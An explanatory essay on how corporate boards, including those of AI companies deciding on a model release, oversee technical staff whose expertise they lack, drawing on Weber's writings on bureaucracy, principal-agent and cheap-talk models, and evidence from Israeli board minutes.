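# Expertise asymmetry between governing boards and the technical staff they oversee

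## Weber on experts and the laymen who command them

A governing board has the final legal say over an organisation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and the largest decisions, and answers for the organisation to owners, members or the public. Many of its members are outside directors, who do not work for the organisation. Where the work is technical, such a board learns nearly everything it knows about that work from the specialists it oversees, and it often lacks the skill to judge what they tell it. This lack of skill is called expertise asymmetry. It can arise in an aircraft maker, a post office or a ministry of defence, and it arises in companies that build artificial intelligence.

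Suppose the board of one such company has to vote on releasing a new system. Part of the system is ordinary code, which one of the directors might be able to follow. The rest is weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. A large model has many billions of them, and nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can read them the way they read code. The directors have forty pages of test results, the chief executive's recommendation to go ahead, and about an hour. One director asks whether the tests were hard enough, and the head of testing answers that they were. The director has no way to tell whether this is true, and the board votes for release.

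Nobody in the room had to lie or break a rule for this to happen. The board used its formal authority, the legal right to decide. The people who were informed had real authority, the effective control over what the organisation decides. Economists call the board a principal, the party for whom others do the work, and the staff its agent, the party that does the work and usually knows more about it. The board's vote ratified a proposal that others had prepared. The staff also had agenda control, since they chose which proposal the directors would see and which alternatives they would not, such as a release to a few hundred testers or a three-month delay.

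The director's trouble could have either of two causes. The staff may have run a test that went badly and left it out of the forty pages. This would be information asymmetry, in which the overseer lacks facts that the staff have, whether or not it could understand them. Or the staff may have left nothing out, and the director still cannot tell a hard test from an easy one. This would be expertise asymmetry, which a longer report would not fix.

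Economists have built formal models of why a principal in this position approves anyway. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the older account, in writing about kings, parliaments and civil servants.

### The dilettante and the expert

The central text is Weber's *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968), a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which was published after his death. By bureaucracy Weber meant a staff of trained, salaried people with fixed areas of responsibility, arranged in a hierarchy, who work from written files and by general rules. Both states and private firms have such staffs. Weber thought this form of organisation had spread because it was technically better than its rivals, and he compared its advantage to that of machine production over work by hand.

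The same advantage makes the staff hard to command. Weber held that in normal conditions the power of a fully developed bureaucracy towers over everything else, and that the political "master" stands before the trained official as a dilettante before an expert. The master may be a whole people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials, a parliament that can vote a government out, an aristocratic council that chooses its own new members (the nearest thing on his list to a board that fills its own vacancies), an elected president, or a king. Their legal powers differ enormously, but on Weber's account they are all in the same basic position towards the people who know the work.

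Weber's example is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia. Frederick was an absolute monarch, so no parliament or court stood in his way, and he issued one angry decree after another to abolish serfdom. The decrees came to nothing because, Weber wrote, officials simply ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

Weber concluded from this that an absolute monarch is in one sense weaker against his officials than any other ruler. Newspapers, parties and a parliament criticise a constitutional king's administration in public, and he learns things from them that his officials would not have told him, while an absolute monarch has only his officials to inform him. A ruler can therefore lose real authority as he gains formal authority, if he gains it by shutting out everyone else who might have informed him.

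Weber tells the story in a single sentence, so it supports only limited conclusions. Frederick's decrees failed in execution, after he had made his decision, whereas the board in the example fails earlier, when it gives its approval. The story also does not show that his officials' superior knowledge defeated him. They may have had their own reasons for keeping serfdom, and Weber acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that social standing can protect an official who defies the crown. He thought that only officials from a class whose support the monarch needs can permanently paralyse the monarch's will.

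### What officials know

Weber explains what the officials' knowledge consists of more fully in *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918) than in *Bureaucracy*. This wartime political tract attacks the way Germany's civil servants had come to govern the country, bypassing its parliament, the Reichstag. The English translation is in Weber's *Political Writings*.

Weber counted only two kinds of knowledge that officials hold. They acquire technical knowledge (*Fachwissen*) through specialist training. They also have official information (*Dienstwissen*), the concrete facts of the case in hand, which a person can get only through the office's files, reports and staff on the spot. Officials create official secrets (*Geheimwissen*) by declaring some of this information confidential. Tholen reads Weber the same way in *Democratic Renewal and the Legitimacy of Bureaucracy*. Official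 secrets are still worth treating separately because they require a different remedy.

The release vote involves all three. Knowing what makes a test of an AI system hard or easy is technical knowledge. What the system did in last month's tests, on the company's own machines, is official information. If someone decides that the board should not hear about one of those tests, its result becomes an official secret.

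A board that lacks technical knowledge needs someone competent to question the staff, and more documents will not help it. To get official information, the board needs access to files, visits to the workplace, and testimony from those who did the work, because even the best specialist cannot assess a test she has never seen. Weber added that the overseer must be able to get these facts without depending on the official's good will. This is hardest when the staff keep secrets, so the overseer also needs the power to compel answers and a rule about what the staff may properly withhold and from whom.

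Weber accepted secrecy in diplomacy, in military planning, and in private firms that have competitors. He called it a scandal that hundreds of people in and around the Reichstag had learned confidential details of the submarine question, which then leaked into the press, and he wanted a small committee bound by confidentiality to handle such matters. But he objected to officials keeping secrets from those who oversee them. A company may have excellent reasons to hide a result from its rivals but none to hide it from its directors, and it can easily use the need for secrecy from rivals as an excuse to keep its directors uninformed. Weber wrote that the "office secret", beyond the areas where the work itself requires secrecy, is bureaucracy's own invention, and that officials defend few things so fanatically.

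How much intention Weber saw in officials' resistance to parliament's inquiries depends a little on the translator. In the 1968 English text of *Bureaucracy*, officials resist from "a sure power instinct". In the version that Harper's printed in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), they resist from "a pure lust for power". The milder 1968 wording doesn't require anyone to be scheming. Staff who find a questioner tiresome and ill-informed, and want to get on with their work, will behave in much the same way.

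### Indispensable and powerless

Weber explicitly rejected the idea that whoever an organisation cannot do without will end up running it, though summaries of his work often omit this. If being indispensable were enough, he argued, slaves would have held power in every economy where they did the work and free men shunned labour as degrading, but they did not. He made the same argument against socialists who expected the working class to gain political power simply because production depended on it. He left open whether the power of officials was growing in modern states, a question he thought had to be settled case by case.

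Weber also says in the chapter that the administrative machine will work for almost anyone who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the highest officials, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck resigned after his long years as German chancellor, he was surprised to see the ministers he had made dependent on him go on running their departments as if some minor figure had left. A monarch can also replace a troublesome official with one of the ambitious juniors who are always waiting for promotion, and an official without private means can seldom afford to risk the post. So a ruler may be unable to replace the staff as a whole but can quite easily replace any one member.

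Weber does not spell out what the official has that the slave lacked, but the rest of his account suggests an answer. A landowner could see for himself whether the harvest was in, but a minister deciding on a railway tariff relies on papers that his officials wrote. Their knowledge becomes part of the decision, which gives them an influence over it that hard or necessary labour does not. The distinction is of some use for boards. Engineers who could bring a company down by walking out have power over its directors, but it is the ordinary bargaining power of people who are hard to replace, and they would have it even if every director were an engineer too.

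Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, objects that *Economy and Society* presents bureaucracy as an abstract model, mostly cut off from the society and the political struggles around it. The book gives little account of how groups fight over power or how different systems of government contain that fight, so he argues that its treatment of bureaucracy does not amount to a theory of politics. If he is right, the dilettante passage establishes that the expert has an advantage but does not explain when that advantage decides the outcome.

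Beetham also supplies the reply, which is that Weber worked out the limits of officials' power in his political writings, where he considered them alongside parties, classes and parliaments. Most of these writings were still untranslated when Beetham wrote. Weber's 1918 tract supports Beetham's point. It explains that officials had such a free hand in Germany because Bismarck had left behind a parliament without power, and the constitution denied that parliament the means of finding anything out. In England, Weber noted, the trained permanent official had just as great an advantage over his minister, yet Parliament kept the administration under control. That the same knowledge gap led to different outcomes seems to me the most useful point in Weber for anyone thinking about oversight, though it rests on his own reading of two countries, one of which he admired a good deal.

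### Rival experts and sworn questions

Weber described two ways in which laymen have tried to keep experts from dominating them. Princes used the older one. As government grew more technical, a ruler could no longer rely on the advice of a few trusted friends, and he began to form standing councils of specialists, which Weber called collegiate bodies. In the developed form, the ruler chairs the council. The expert responsible for a matter explains it in a formal position paper, the other members vote and give their reasons, and the ruler then approves or rejects the result by edict. He draws on the experts' knowledge while using the others to keep any one of them in check.

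To use this device, the ruler only has to notice that two experts disagree and make each answer the other in front of him. He does not need to understand the subject himself. The device does not help him when the experts all agree for a bad reason, such as having trained in the same school or standing to gain from the same decision. Weber remarked that officials share an interest in keeping their apparatus going. He declined to say how well the councils had worked because he thought no general answer was possible. They were slow and full of friction and compromise, and they faded once rulers wanted quick, unified decisions and parliaments and public criticism had developed outside them.

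The newer remedy is a parliament's right of inquiry, which Weber was campaigning for. He wanted Reichstag committees to be able to hold systematic cross-examinations under oath, with experts taking part, and to summon the departmental officials concerned. He also wanted them to have access to files and to inspect things on the spot where a case required it. The Reichstag had none of these rights. Weber wrote that without the right to cross-examine, the constitution condemned it to "amateurish stupidity", and that without access to files and inspections, it was condemned to ignorance as well. These two conditions correspond almost exactly to expertise asymmetry and information asymmetry.

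Weber did not expect the committees to sit all the time or to publish long reports. Their right to question officials was for occasional use and was valuable mostly as a possibility, since a department head who knows that a committee could question him under oath will give a proper account without being questioned. Weber also did not think that a parliament could rely on whatever knowledge its members happened to have. If a member was a specialist, or had a friend who was one, that was a private coincidence and no substitute for organised questioning. Even a minister who had been a specialist would usually know less about the department's business than his permanent under-secretary. Weber thought this was as it should be, because specialists know the means, but choosing the goals is not a matter of expertise.

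The right to start an inquiry turned out to matter as much as the inquiry's powers. In *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, Röben (2002) recounts Weber's argument that a qualified minority of members should be able to call for one. The majority in a parliament usually supports the government and would rather protect it. Article 34 of the Weimar Constitution, adopted after the monarchy fell, gave the right to one fifth of the members and let the same fraction insist on particular evidence. Article 44 of the Basic Law, Germany's present constitution, sets the threshold at one quarter. Its drafters raised it because radical parties had abused inquiries in the Weimar years.

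German courts have repeatedly had to defend a committee minority's right to seek evidence against the majority. In April 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a committee's majority may not simply outvote a qualified minority that asks for evidence. The majority has to give reasons, such as that the request falls outside the committee's mandate or serves only to cause delay. A lone director with doubts on a board of ten, whose colleagues chose the chief executive and want to keep trusting him, is in a similar position but seldom has a comparable right.

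### From ministries to company boards

In *Bureaucracy*, Weber says that one must distinguish collegiate councils from the supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) of a joint-stock company. A council consists largely of experts and serves a layman above it, whereas a supervisory board is itself the overseer, and its members may well be laymen. Applying his account to boards therefore means treating the board as the ruler, and that step needs some defence.

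Much of the defence comes from Weber. He insisted that private firms and states have fundamentally the same kind of office, with trained staff, files and a hierarchy. He also thought some directors had formal authority but contributed little. In the 1918 tract he mentions the notables whose names decorate the boards of limited companies, and observes that in all organisations paid employees do more and more of the real work while the rest becomes window-dressing.

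Market discipline is the strongest reason for caution. Weber thought that business people were the only group whose expert knowledge exceeded that of state officials, because an official who gets his statistics wrong suffers nothing, whereas a firm that miscalculates loses money and may fail. A board can recognize a loss without understanding any engineering. Losses are therefore a real substitute for expertise when products sell or fail within the year, but a poor one when the mistake is a rare fault that surfaces years later, after a run of good results has persuaded everybody that the staff know what they are doing.

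A board is in some ways worse placed than a parliament to uncover what its staff keep secret. Weber observed that secrets are safer in the books of an enterprise than in the files of a public authority. Directors also have no opposition party and, on most technical matters, no informed press to tell them what the staff have left out, so their position is closer to Frederick's than to a constitutional king's. But a board can normally order its employees to produce a file, which the Reichstag could not do. A determined board should therefore be able to close much of the information gap itself, provided it knows which file to ask for. To understand the file, it also needs someone competent who does not answer to the people who wrote it.

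## Why an overseer approves what it cannot check: the principal-agent models

Weber described rulers who give way to officials because the officials know more. Economists later built models of the same relationship, in which both sides understand their position and each does the best it can. The principal has full legal power and no illusions about the agent's motives, and in many of these models she still approves most of what he proposes. (Economists often make the principal "she" and the agent "he" to keep the two apart.)

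Much of the economics of company boards starts from managers' conflicts of interest. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) begins with the separation of ownership from control in large companies and lists the problems it causes: managers who enrich themselves at the company's expense, work too little, spend on perks, or expand the business too far. The list does not include a board's lack of skill, so a model built for these problems may fail when directors could not judge the evidence even if they had all of it.

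### Who proposes and who approves

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiation (drawing up a proposal), ratification (choosing it for action), implementation, and monitoring (checking the results and rewarding the people responsible accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". In the release vote, the staff wrote the proposal and will carry it out, while the directors approve it and later review the results.

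The theory is about which organisations survive. Managers who do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions will tend to serve themselves unless somebody else controls those decisions. Large companies, big law partnerships, mutual insurers and charities are all in this position, and nearly all have some kind of board with the power to hire, dismiss and pay the chief managers.

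The staff still initiate proposals because much of what they know takes a long time to pass on. An engineer might need months to explain to a director all she knows about one piece of test equipment, so it is easier to let her write the proposal. The division of labour that makes a board necessary therefore also leaves the board without much of what the staff know.

Fama and Jensen expect a company board to make up for what it doesn't know in several ways. They want some of the top managers to sit on it, so that each can report on the others' proposals as well as his own. The board also hears from more junior managers, and colleagues who work side by side learn things about one another that no superior could observe. Outside directors, who mostly hold senior posts elsewhere, have reputations for competent oversight to protect. If all this fails, the share price drops and an outsider can buy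 the company and replace the board.

Fama and Jensen find that a nonprofit's board usually has few or no employees as voting members and often chooses its own successors, because a nonprofit has no shares for an outsider to buy. Their closest case to an inexpert board is a private university, whose trustees are mainly donors rather than experts in teaching or research. The trustees rely on the judgement of faculty senates, appointments committees and reviewers from other universities. Deans and presidents also serve fixed terms, and the end of a term triggers an evaluation whether or not any trustee has noticed a problem. The president can't easily suspend these rules.

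This explains why so many organisations have boards, but it explains little about how well those boards ratify proposals. A board that approved every proposal unread would still have the right role in the four-step scheme. Fama and Jensen would reply that an organisation with such a board suffers in competition with others. But competition, like market discipline in general, is little help against rare faults.

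### Why an uninformed principal says yes

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain what happens at ratification, which the four steps do not explain. They take their approach from Weber, and the first example they list is a board and its management.

In this model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. At least three possible projects look alike to both at the start. The principal's favourite would earn her a profit of B, and the agent's favourite would give him a private benefit of b, such as a better career or less tedious work. If they carry out the agent's favourite, the principal's expected profit is αB, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well the agent's preferences serve her. Likewise, the agent's expected benefit from the principal's favourite is βb. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that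 neither would pick a project blindly.

Each side then decides how much effort to put into studying the projects. The principal learns what all of them are worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent's probability of learning this is e. If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite and ignores the agent's advice. If she is uninformed, she can do nothing and get zero, pick a project at random and risk the terrible one, or accept the agent's proposal and get αB on average. She accepts the proposal, although she has the authority to overrule him, because she could only guess at an alternative.

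Suppose the principal is informed with probability E = 0.1 and the agent with probability e = 0.8. The principal decides 10% of cases from her own knowledge. In the other 90% she is uninformed, and the agent has a proposal ready in 80% of those, so his proposals decide 72% of all cases (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The principal holds all the formal authority, but both are informed in only 8% of cases, so she can contradict an informed agent in at most 8% of cases, however willing she is to use her power.

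The principal's expected return, leaving aside the effort of her own study, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. Raising E does not necessarily increase this return, because the agent's effort depends on hers. His knowledge affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, which happens in a share 1 − E of cases, so he has less reason to learn anything as she studies more.

Suppose the agent's cost of study rises with the square of e, and he chooses e = 0.8 when E is 0.1. If the principal raises E to 0.5, he cuts e to about 0.44, and the share of cases in which they carry out a project falls from 82% to 72%. If α is 0.5, her expected return still rises, from 0.46B to 0.61B, because she more often gets the project she wants. If α is 0.9, it falls from about 0.75B to 0.70B, even before subtracting the cost of her extra study. Her return is the same at both levels of E when α is about 0.8.

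The discouraging effect of closer checking applies to open-ended work, where the staff are looking for the best design and the board might reject what they find. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with one in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax fraud. In that model, closer checking makes the agent behave better. A board that asks whether the staff ran the tests they had promised is checking for this kind of misconduct.

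Several ordinary facts about boards keep E low. Directors have many matters to oversee, and Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with more subordinates studies each one's work less. Urgency also lowers E, because when delay is harmful the principal looks at the proposal briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved are usually forced to rubber-stamp it.

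Having ten directors instead of one can help or hurt. If they share the gain from good oversight equally, a director who reads the papers closely does all the work of reading them but gets only a tenth of the benefit, and may leave it to the others. But more directors can also catch more. If each can easily reach a 10% chance of spotting a problem, but no higher, ten working independently have a 65% chance that at least one will spot it. If all ten have a background in finance and the problem is in the engineering, though, they will probably all miss it.

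The model also assumes that effort produces knowledge. This fits a director who has not read the file, but one who couldn't understand it after a month of reading has an E close to zero however hard she works. The model therefore handles information asymmetry well but treats expertise asymmetry only as an extreme case, in which learning takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who is uninformed says so and recommends doing nothing, since a blind choice could hurt him too. That accounts for the 18% of cases in which nothing happens. Real staff may not know that they are uninformed. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies principal-agent theory to AI systems that carry out long tasks for their users, and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail with systems whose decisions nobody can interpret. An AI company's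 staff are in the principal's position toward their own product, so the board may be relying on specialists who are also taking something on trust.

### When a bad approval costs more than a good one gains

In the basic model, the worst result of approving the agent's proposal is a missed opportunity for the principal. Aghion and Tirole mention harmful proposals only in a footnote and a few remarks, so the following calculation extends their model. Suppose the board gains B from a good proposal and loses L from a bad one. If the proposal is good with probability q, approval is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average, which is at least zero only when q is at least L/(B + L).

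If a bad approval would lose as much as a good one would gain, the board needs only a 50% chance that the proposal is good. If it would lose nine times as much, the board needs 90%, and if it would lose 99 times as much, 99%. Trusting the staff because they are usually right is therefore sensible for most proposals but reckless for a few. Staff who have been right 19 times out of 20 are excellent, but a board that knows nothing else about their next proposal should still refuse it if it could lose 99 times what it could gain, because their 95% record falls short of the 99% required.

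The answer also depends on whose loss L is. A company can't lose more than everything it owns. If that is nine times the gain, a board that thinks only of its shareholders will approve at 90%. If further harm to the public would bring the total loss to 99 times the gain, the right threshold for everyone together is 99%. The directors could then approve at 95% without misjudging their own interests.

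Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, derive the same threshold for a principal who must accept or reject a project without advice. They then add an expert who has seen some evidence and gets an extra private gain if the principal accepts. If this gain is small enough, the principal is better off following his recommendation, even though he sometimes recommends projects she would have rejected had she seen the evidence. If the gain is too large, she should ignore him, which means rejecting every project when her threshold is high.

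In their model, the expert suffers the full loss from a bad project, as the principal does. That assumption matters a great deal when the loss is large. Suppose L is 99 times B and 95% of proposals are sound. The staff run a test that scores each project between 0 and 1, and sound projects tend to score higher, in the simple linear pattern that Garfagnini and colleagues use for illustration. The staff report honestly whether they favour release, but they set the passing score themselves.

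Staff who would feel the whole loss recommend release only when the score is above about 0.84. They pass 30% of the sound projects and under 3% of the faulty ones. A project they recommend is sound with probability 99.5%, so the board should approve it. If the staff use the same test and still don't lie, but would feel only a tenth of the loss, perhaps because the worst that can happen to them is having to find another job, their cut-off falls to about 0.34. They then pass 88% of the sound projects and 43% of the faulty ones. A project they recommend is sound with probability 97.5%, and the board should refuse it.

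The directors can't see the cut-off and may not understand the score, but they can count how often the staff recommend release. In this example, the cautious staff recommend it for 28% of all proposals, and the others for 86%. A board whose staff almost always recommend release therefore has some reason to give each recommendation less weight. The count is only a rough guide in practice, because staff often drop their weakest projects before the board hears of them. There is also no reliable way to tell 97.5% from 99.5% for a new kind of product. The threshold is how sure a board needs to be, and if the staff can't say where such confidence would come from, the board already has a reason to delay.

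A footnote in Aghion and Tirole's paper describes how a principal can protect herself without having to find the best project. If one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not that one. He has reason to provide the proof, since he gets nothing if she refuses. The method requires what economists call hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and at no cost. Soft information is a claim that the principal can only believe or disbelieve. A page of test results may be hard information to another engineer but soft information to a lawyer on the board. An inexpert board that wants to use this method therefore needs someone on its own side who can read the proof.

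### How much the board can learn by asking

When the board can't verify what it hears, it has to judge how much to believe. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed speaker and a listener who acts on what she hears. Both know that their interests differ, and the speaker may say anything without penalty. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found that the theorem was correct but its published proof contained incorrect statements, and they repaired the proof.

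Suppose the right size for a product's first release is between 0 (nobody gets it) and 1 (everybody does). Every size in that range is equally likely to be right, and only the staff know which one is. The board wants the right size, while the staff want one 0.1 larger. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and the size it wants.

If the board believed an exact figure, the staff would add 0.1 to it. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, the staff would add more, and the exact figure would soon mean nothing. The board can still believe the staff if they send one of two vague messages, "small" when the right size is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. The board then chooses the middle of the range it is told, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". When the right size is exactly 0.3, the staff would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15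 and 0.65, so they don't mind which message they send. At any other size, they prefer to send the true one.

A third message is impossible at this level of bias. To keep the staff honest at each boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

With two messages, the board's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. If the board let the staff decide, the release would always be 0.1 too large and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. The board therefore loses about three times as much by listening and deciding for itself as it would by delegating. The staff would also prefer to decide, since they would then get exactly what they want.

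| Difference in what the two sides want | Messages that survive | Board's loss if it listens and decides | Board's loss if it delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, generalized this into a case for delegation, arguing that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent unless the conflict between them is too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the table, delegation is better for the principal until the difference reaches about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for boards, whose power over technical matters is often little more than a veto.

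The result holds for decisions of degree, such as the size of a release or a budget, but not for a plain yes or no. For yes-or-no decisions, Garfagnini and colleagues find that listening to the expert and delegating to the expert lead to the same decisions when the expert's bias is small. When the bias is large, the principal does better to keep the decision and say no. If she also has some information of her own, keeping the decision and following or overruling the expert's advice is better than delegating. So a board gives up little by keeping the final vote on a release, although, by Aghion and Tirole's argument, staff may put less work into proposals they expect the board to overrule.

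Later papers have found other exceptions to Dessein's conclusion. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports more believable, and for some levels of conflict the minister does better this way than by delegating. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to learn. He learns only which option he prefers if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to persuade someone else, he has a reason to study what matters to her as well. This seems the more important point for a board, since staff who must convince a safety-minded director may run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

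*Informational control and organizational design* overturns the result for a principal who can make the expert's information less precise without learning its content. A board would hardly want less precise safety tests, so this exception is of little practical use.

In the two-message model, the board can decode "large" as 0.65 because it knows which way the staff lean and by how much. An actual board may not know whether its engineers want to launch early for the glory or late to protect themselves. It may also be wrong about the scale. A director who doesn't understand what makes one kind of release riskier than another can't be sure what "large" means, even if she thinks the speaker is honest.

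### One proposal and what happens if the board refuses it

Staff who control the agenda can also get their way with a fully informed board. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied an official who wants high public spending and proposes a single amount to voters. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law or custom. The official therefore proposes the highest amount that voters will still prefer to the fallback.

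The release vote works the same way. Suppose the directors want three more months of testing and the staff want none. The directors dislike one month too few as much as one month too many. If refusing means missing the season and waiting twelve months, the directors must choose between a release three months too early and one nine months too late, so they approve immediate release. If refusing means waiting only four months, one more than they want, they will accept no less than two months of testing, so the staff will propose two.

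The directors want the same thing in both cases and fully understand the choice, so only the fallback has changed. A board can therefore gain a good deal by deciding in advance what happens if it refuses, for instance with a rule that a refused release comes back in four months with further test results. Staff, in turn, benefit from making refusal look disastrous, and a director with no technical background will find it hard to tell whether it would be.

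Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who can't amend the proposal, any company director can normally propose a three-month delay or send the paper back and ask for other options. In the model, that right would end the staff's advantage. In a real boardroom, it helps only if somebody there knows that a three-month delay is technically possible. If the directors have to ask the staff, the staff regain control of the agenda.

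### What a chief executive keeps from a strict board

A board that monitors its chief executive more closely may learn less from him. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) consider a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can give him better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely and may discover that the company's good results owed more to luck than to his ability. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so sharing information with it is riskier for him. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

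Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice at 10 and keeping his job at 100. He will tell the board about a problem only if doing so raises his chance of dismissal by less than 10 percentage points. If the directors know so little about the subject that their advice is worth only 1, the limit falls to 1 point. An inexpert board is therefore told about fewer problems, because it has so little to offer in return, and it also understands less of what it is told.

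Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result by letting the agent share something that would make the principal's own study easier. A subordinate shares it only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.8, the principal's favourite project would have to give him, on average, more than 80% of what he would get from his own. The better informed he is, the less he gains from her being informed too. In the basic model, an agent who has been given the decision outright loses nothing by helping her learn.

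Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, add that chief executives may be able to entrench themselves by choosing complex projects, which increase their information advantage. In that case, the chief executive has partly chosen the gap in knowledge. Baldenius and Meng find that shareholders may respond by committing to a board made up mostly of advisers. Like Adams and Ferreira, they therefore make a case for less monitoring.

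That conclusion would be risky for a board whose main task is to prevent a disaster. Both models determine what is best for shareholders, and both assume that the directors have useful advice to give. A friendly board without such advice gains little from being friendly. Even if the directors do hear more, they need to be willing to act on the rare report that calls for a refusal, and a chief executive who knows they are willing still has a reason to withhold that report.

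### Rivals, inspections and complaints

A board is in a better position when the staff can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that began in 1981 with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A sceptical listener can then infer much of what is being withheld. Suppose a director knows that the staff ran five safety tests, and they show her three passes. She infers that the other two were failures, because the staff would have shown her a fourth pass if they had one. Staff who expect this reasoning gain nothing by withholding a mildly bad result, because the director would assume it was the worst one possible.

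The director has to know that there were five tests, because if she thinks there were three, she sees a perfect record. She also has to know that the staff want the release, or she can't interpret their silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between informants could replace this knowledge. They found that it could when the informants' interests were sufficiently opposed. If every wrong decision leaves some informant worse off than the right one would, and that informant can prove the truth, the listener only has to let everyone speak and doesn't need to work out what anyone has left out. Weber's princes, who made one expert answer another, relied on the same idea.

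Suppose a company's product team presents the three passes and its security team presents the two failures. The lay director now has all five results without having known how many to ask for. This works only if both teams have access to the results and at least one person would lose by a bad release and is free to speak. That may not be the case if everybody on both teams owns shares that will jump in value on launch day. The board must also be able to recognise proof. If the product team answers that the two failures came from faulty equipment and the security team denies it, the directors are again comparing two claims they can't check, although they now know there is a dispute and might hire somebody to settle it.

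A board also has to decide when to start asking questions. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways the United States Congress could supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it had sensibly preferred alarms, which take less of legislators' time and direct them to the problems voters care about.

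A rough calculation shows why a board might rely on complaints as an alarm. If directors closely examine a random 20 of the 1,000 important technical decisions a company makes in a year, they have a 2% chance of examining any particular bad one, and they may not recognise it as bad. Suppose the bad decision harms someone who notices 60% of the time and complains half of those times. The alarm then rings in 30% of cases, and the person complaining can explain what went wrong.

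An alarm works only when someone is already being harmed and knows why. Customers who are overcharged can complain the same week. When a decision creates a small chance of a disaster, nobody outside the company has anything to complain about until the disaster happens. Before then, usually only the staff who understand the risk can raise an alarm, and they would be complaining about their own employer to directors the chief executive may have chosen. A board that relies on complaints must therefore protect the people who bring them and give them a way to reach the directors without going through management. Otherwise it has to patrol for problems, and it must send someone with technical expertise because the directors wouldn't recognise most of what they saw.

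## What board minutes and studies of director expertise show

Weber and the economists both give reason to expect that a board will approve nearly everything its staff propose. Boards meet in private, so most researchers have had to infer what happens there from what companies publish afterwards. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses more direct evidence, the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake.

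### Eleven companies' minutes

The government owned nine of the eleven companies outright. All eleven belonged to a group of 34 that included ports, utilities and arms makers. *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), an earlier version of the article, describes the method. Each company supplied uncensored minutes for one calendar year between 2007 and 2009, with a record of what everybody in the room had said. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and ran to 4,758 pages.

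Schwartz-Ziv coded the minutes by hand and went over them at least twice. She divided them into 2,459 items, of which 1,422 ended in a decision and 1,037 were updates that required none. For each item, she noted the subject, whether the directors had more than one option, whether they asked for more information, and whether they changed the proposal or developed their own policy. For decisions, she also noted how the directors voted.

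| What the board did | Average company | Lowest company | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had two or more options (share of decisions) | 1.0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal (share of decisions) | 2.5% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Split its vote (share of decisions) | 3.3% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Asked for more information or an update (share of all items) | 8.0% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
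| Made small changes to a proposal (share of all items) | 4.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Took a large part in shaping the outcome (share of all items) | 3.4% | 0% | 7.7% |

(The abstract of the 2011 version gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive. That is the rate of split votes, and the published abstract has the correct figure, 2.5%.)

In 99% of decisions, then, the directors could only accept or reject a single proposal, which is a nearly pure form of agenda control. Management did not always force this on them. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about accounting assumptions that dramatically affected the results, and the board had to choose between two sets. The directors refused and told the parties to agree on one. They chose only after the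 dispute had gone on for months.

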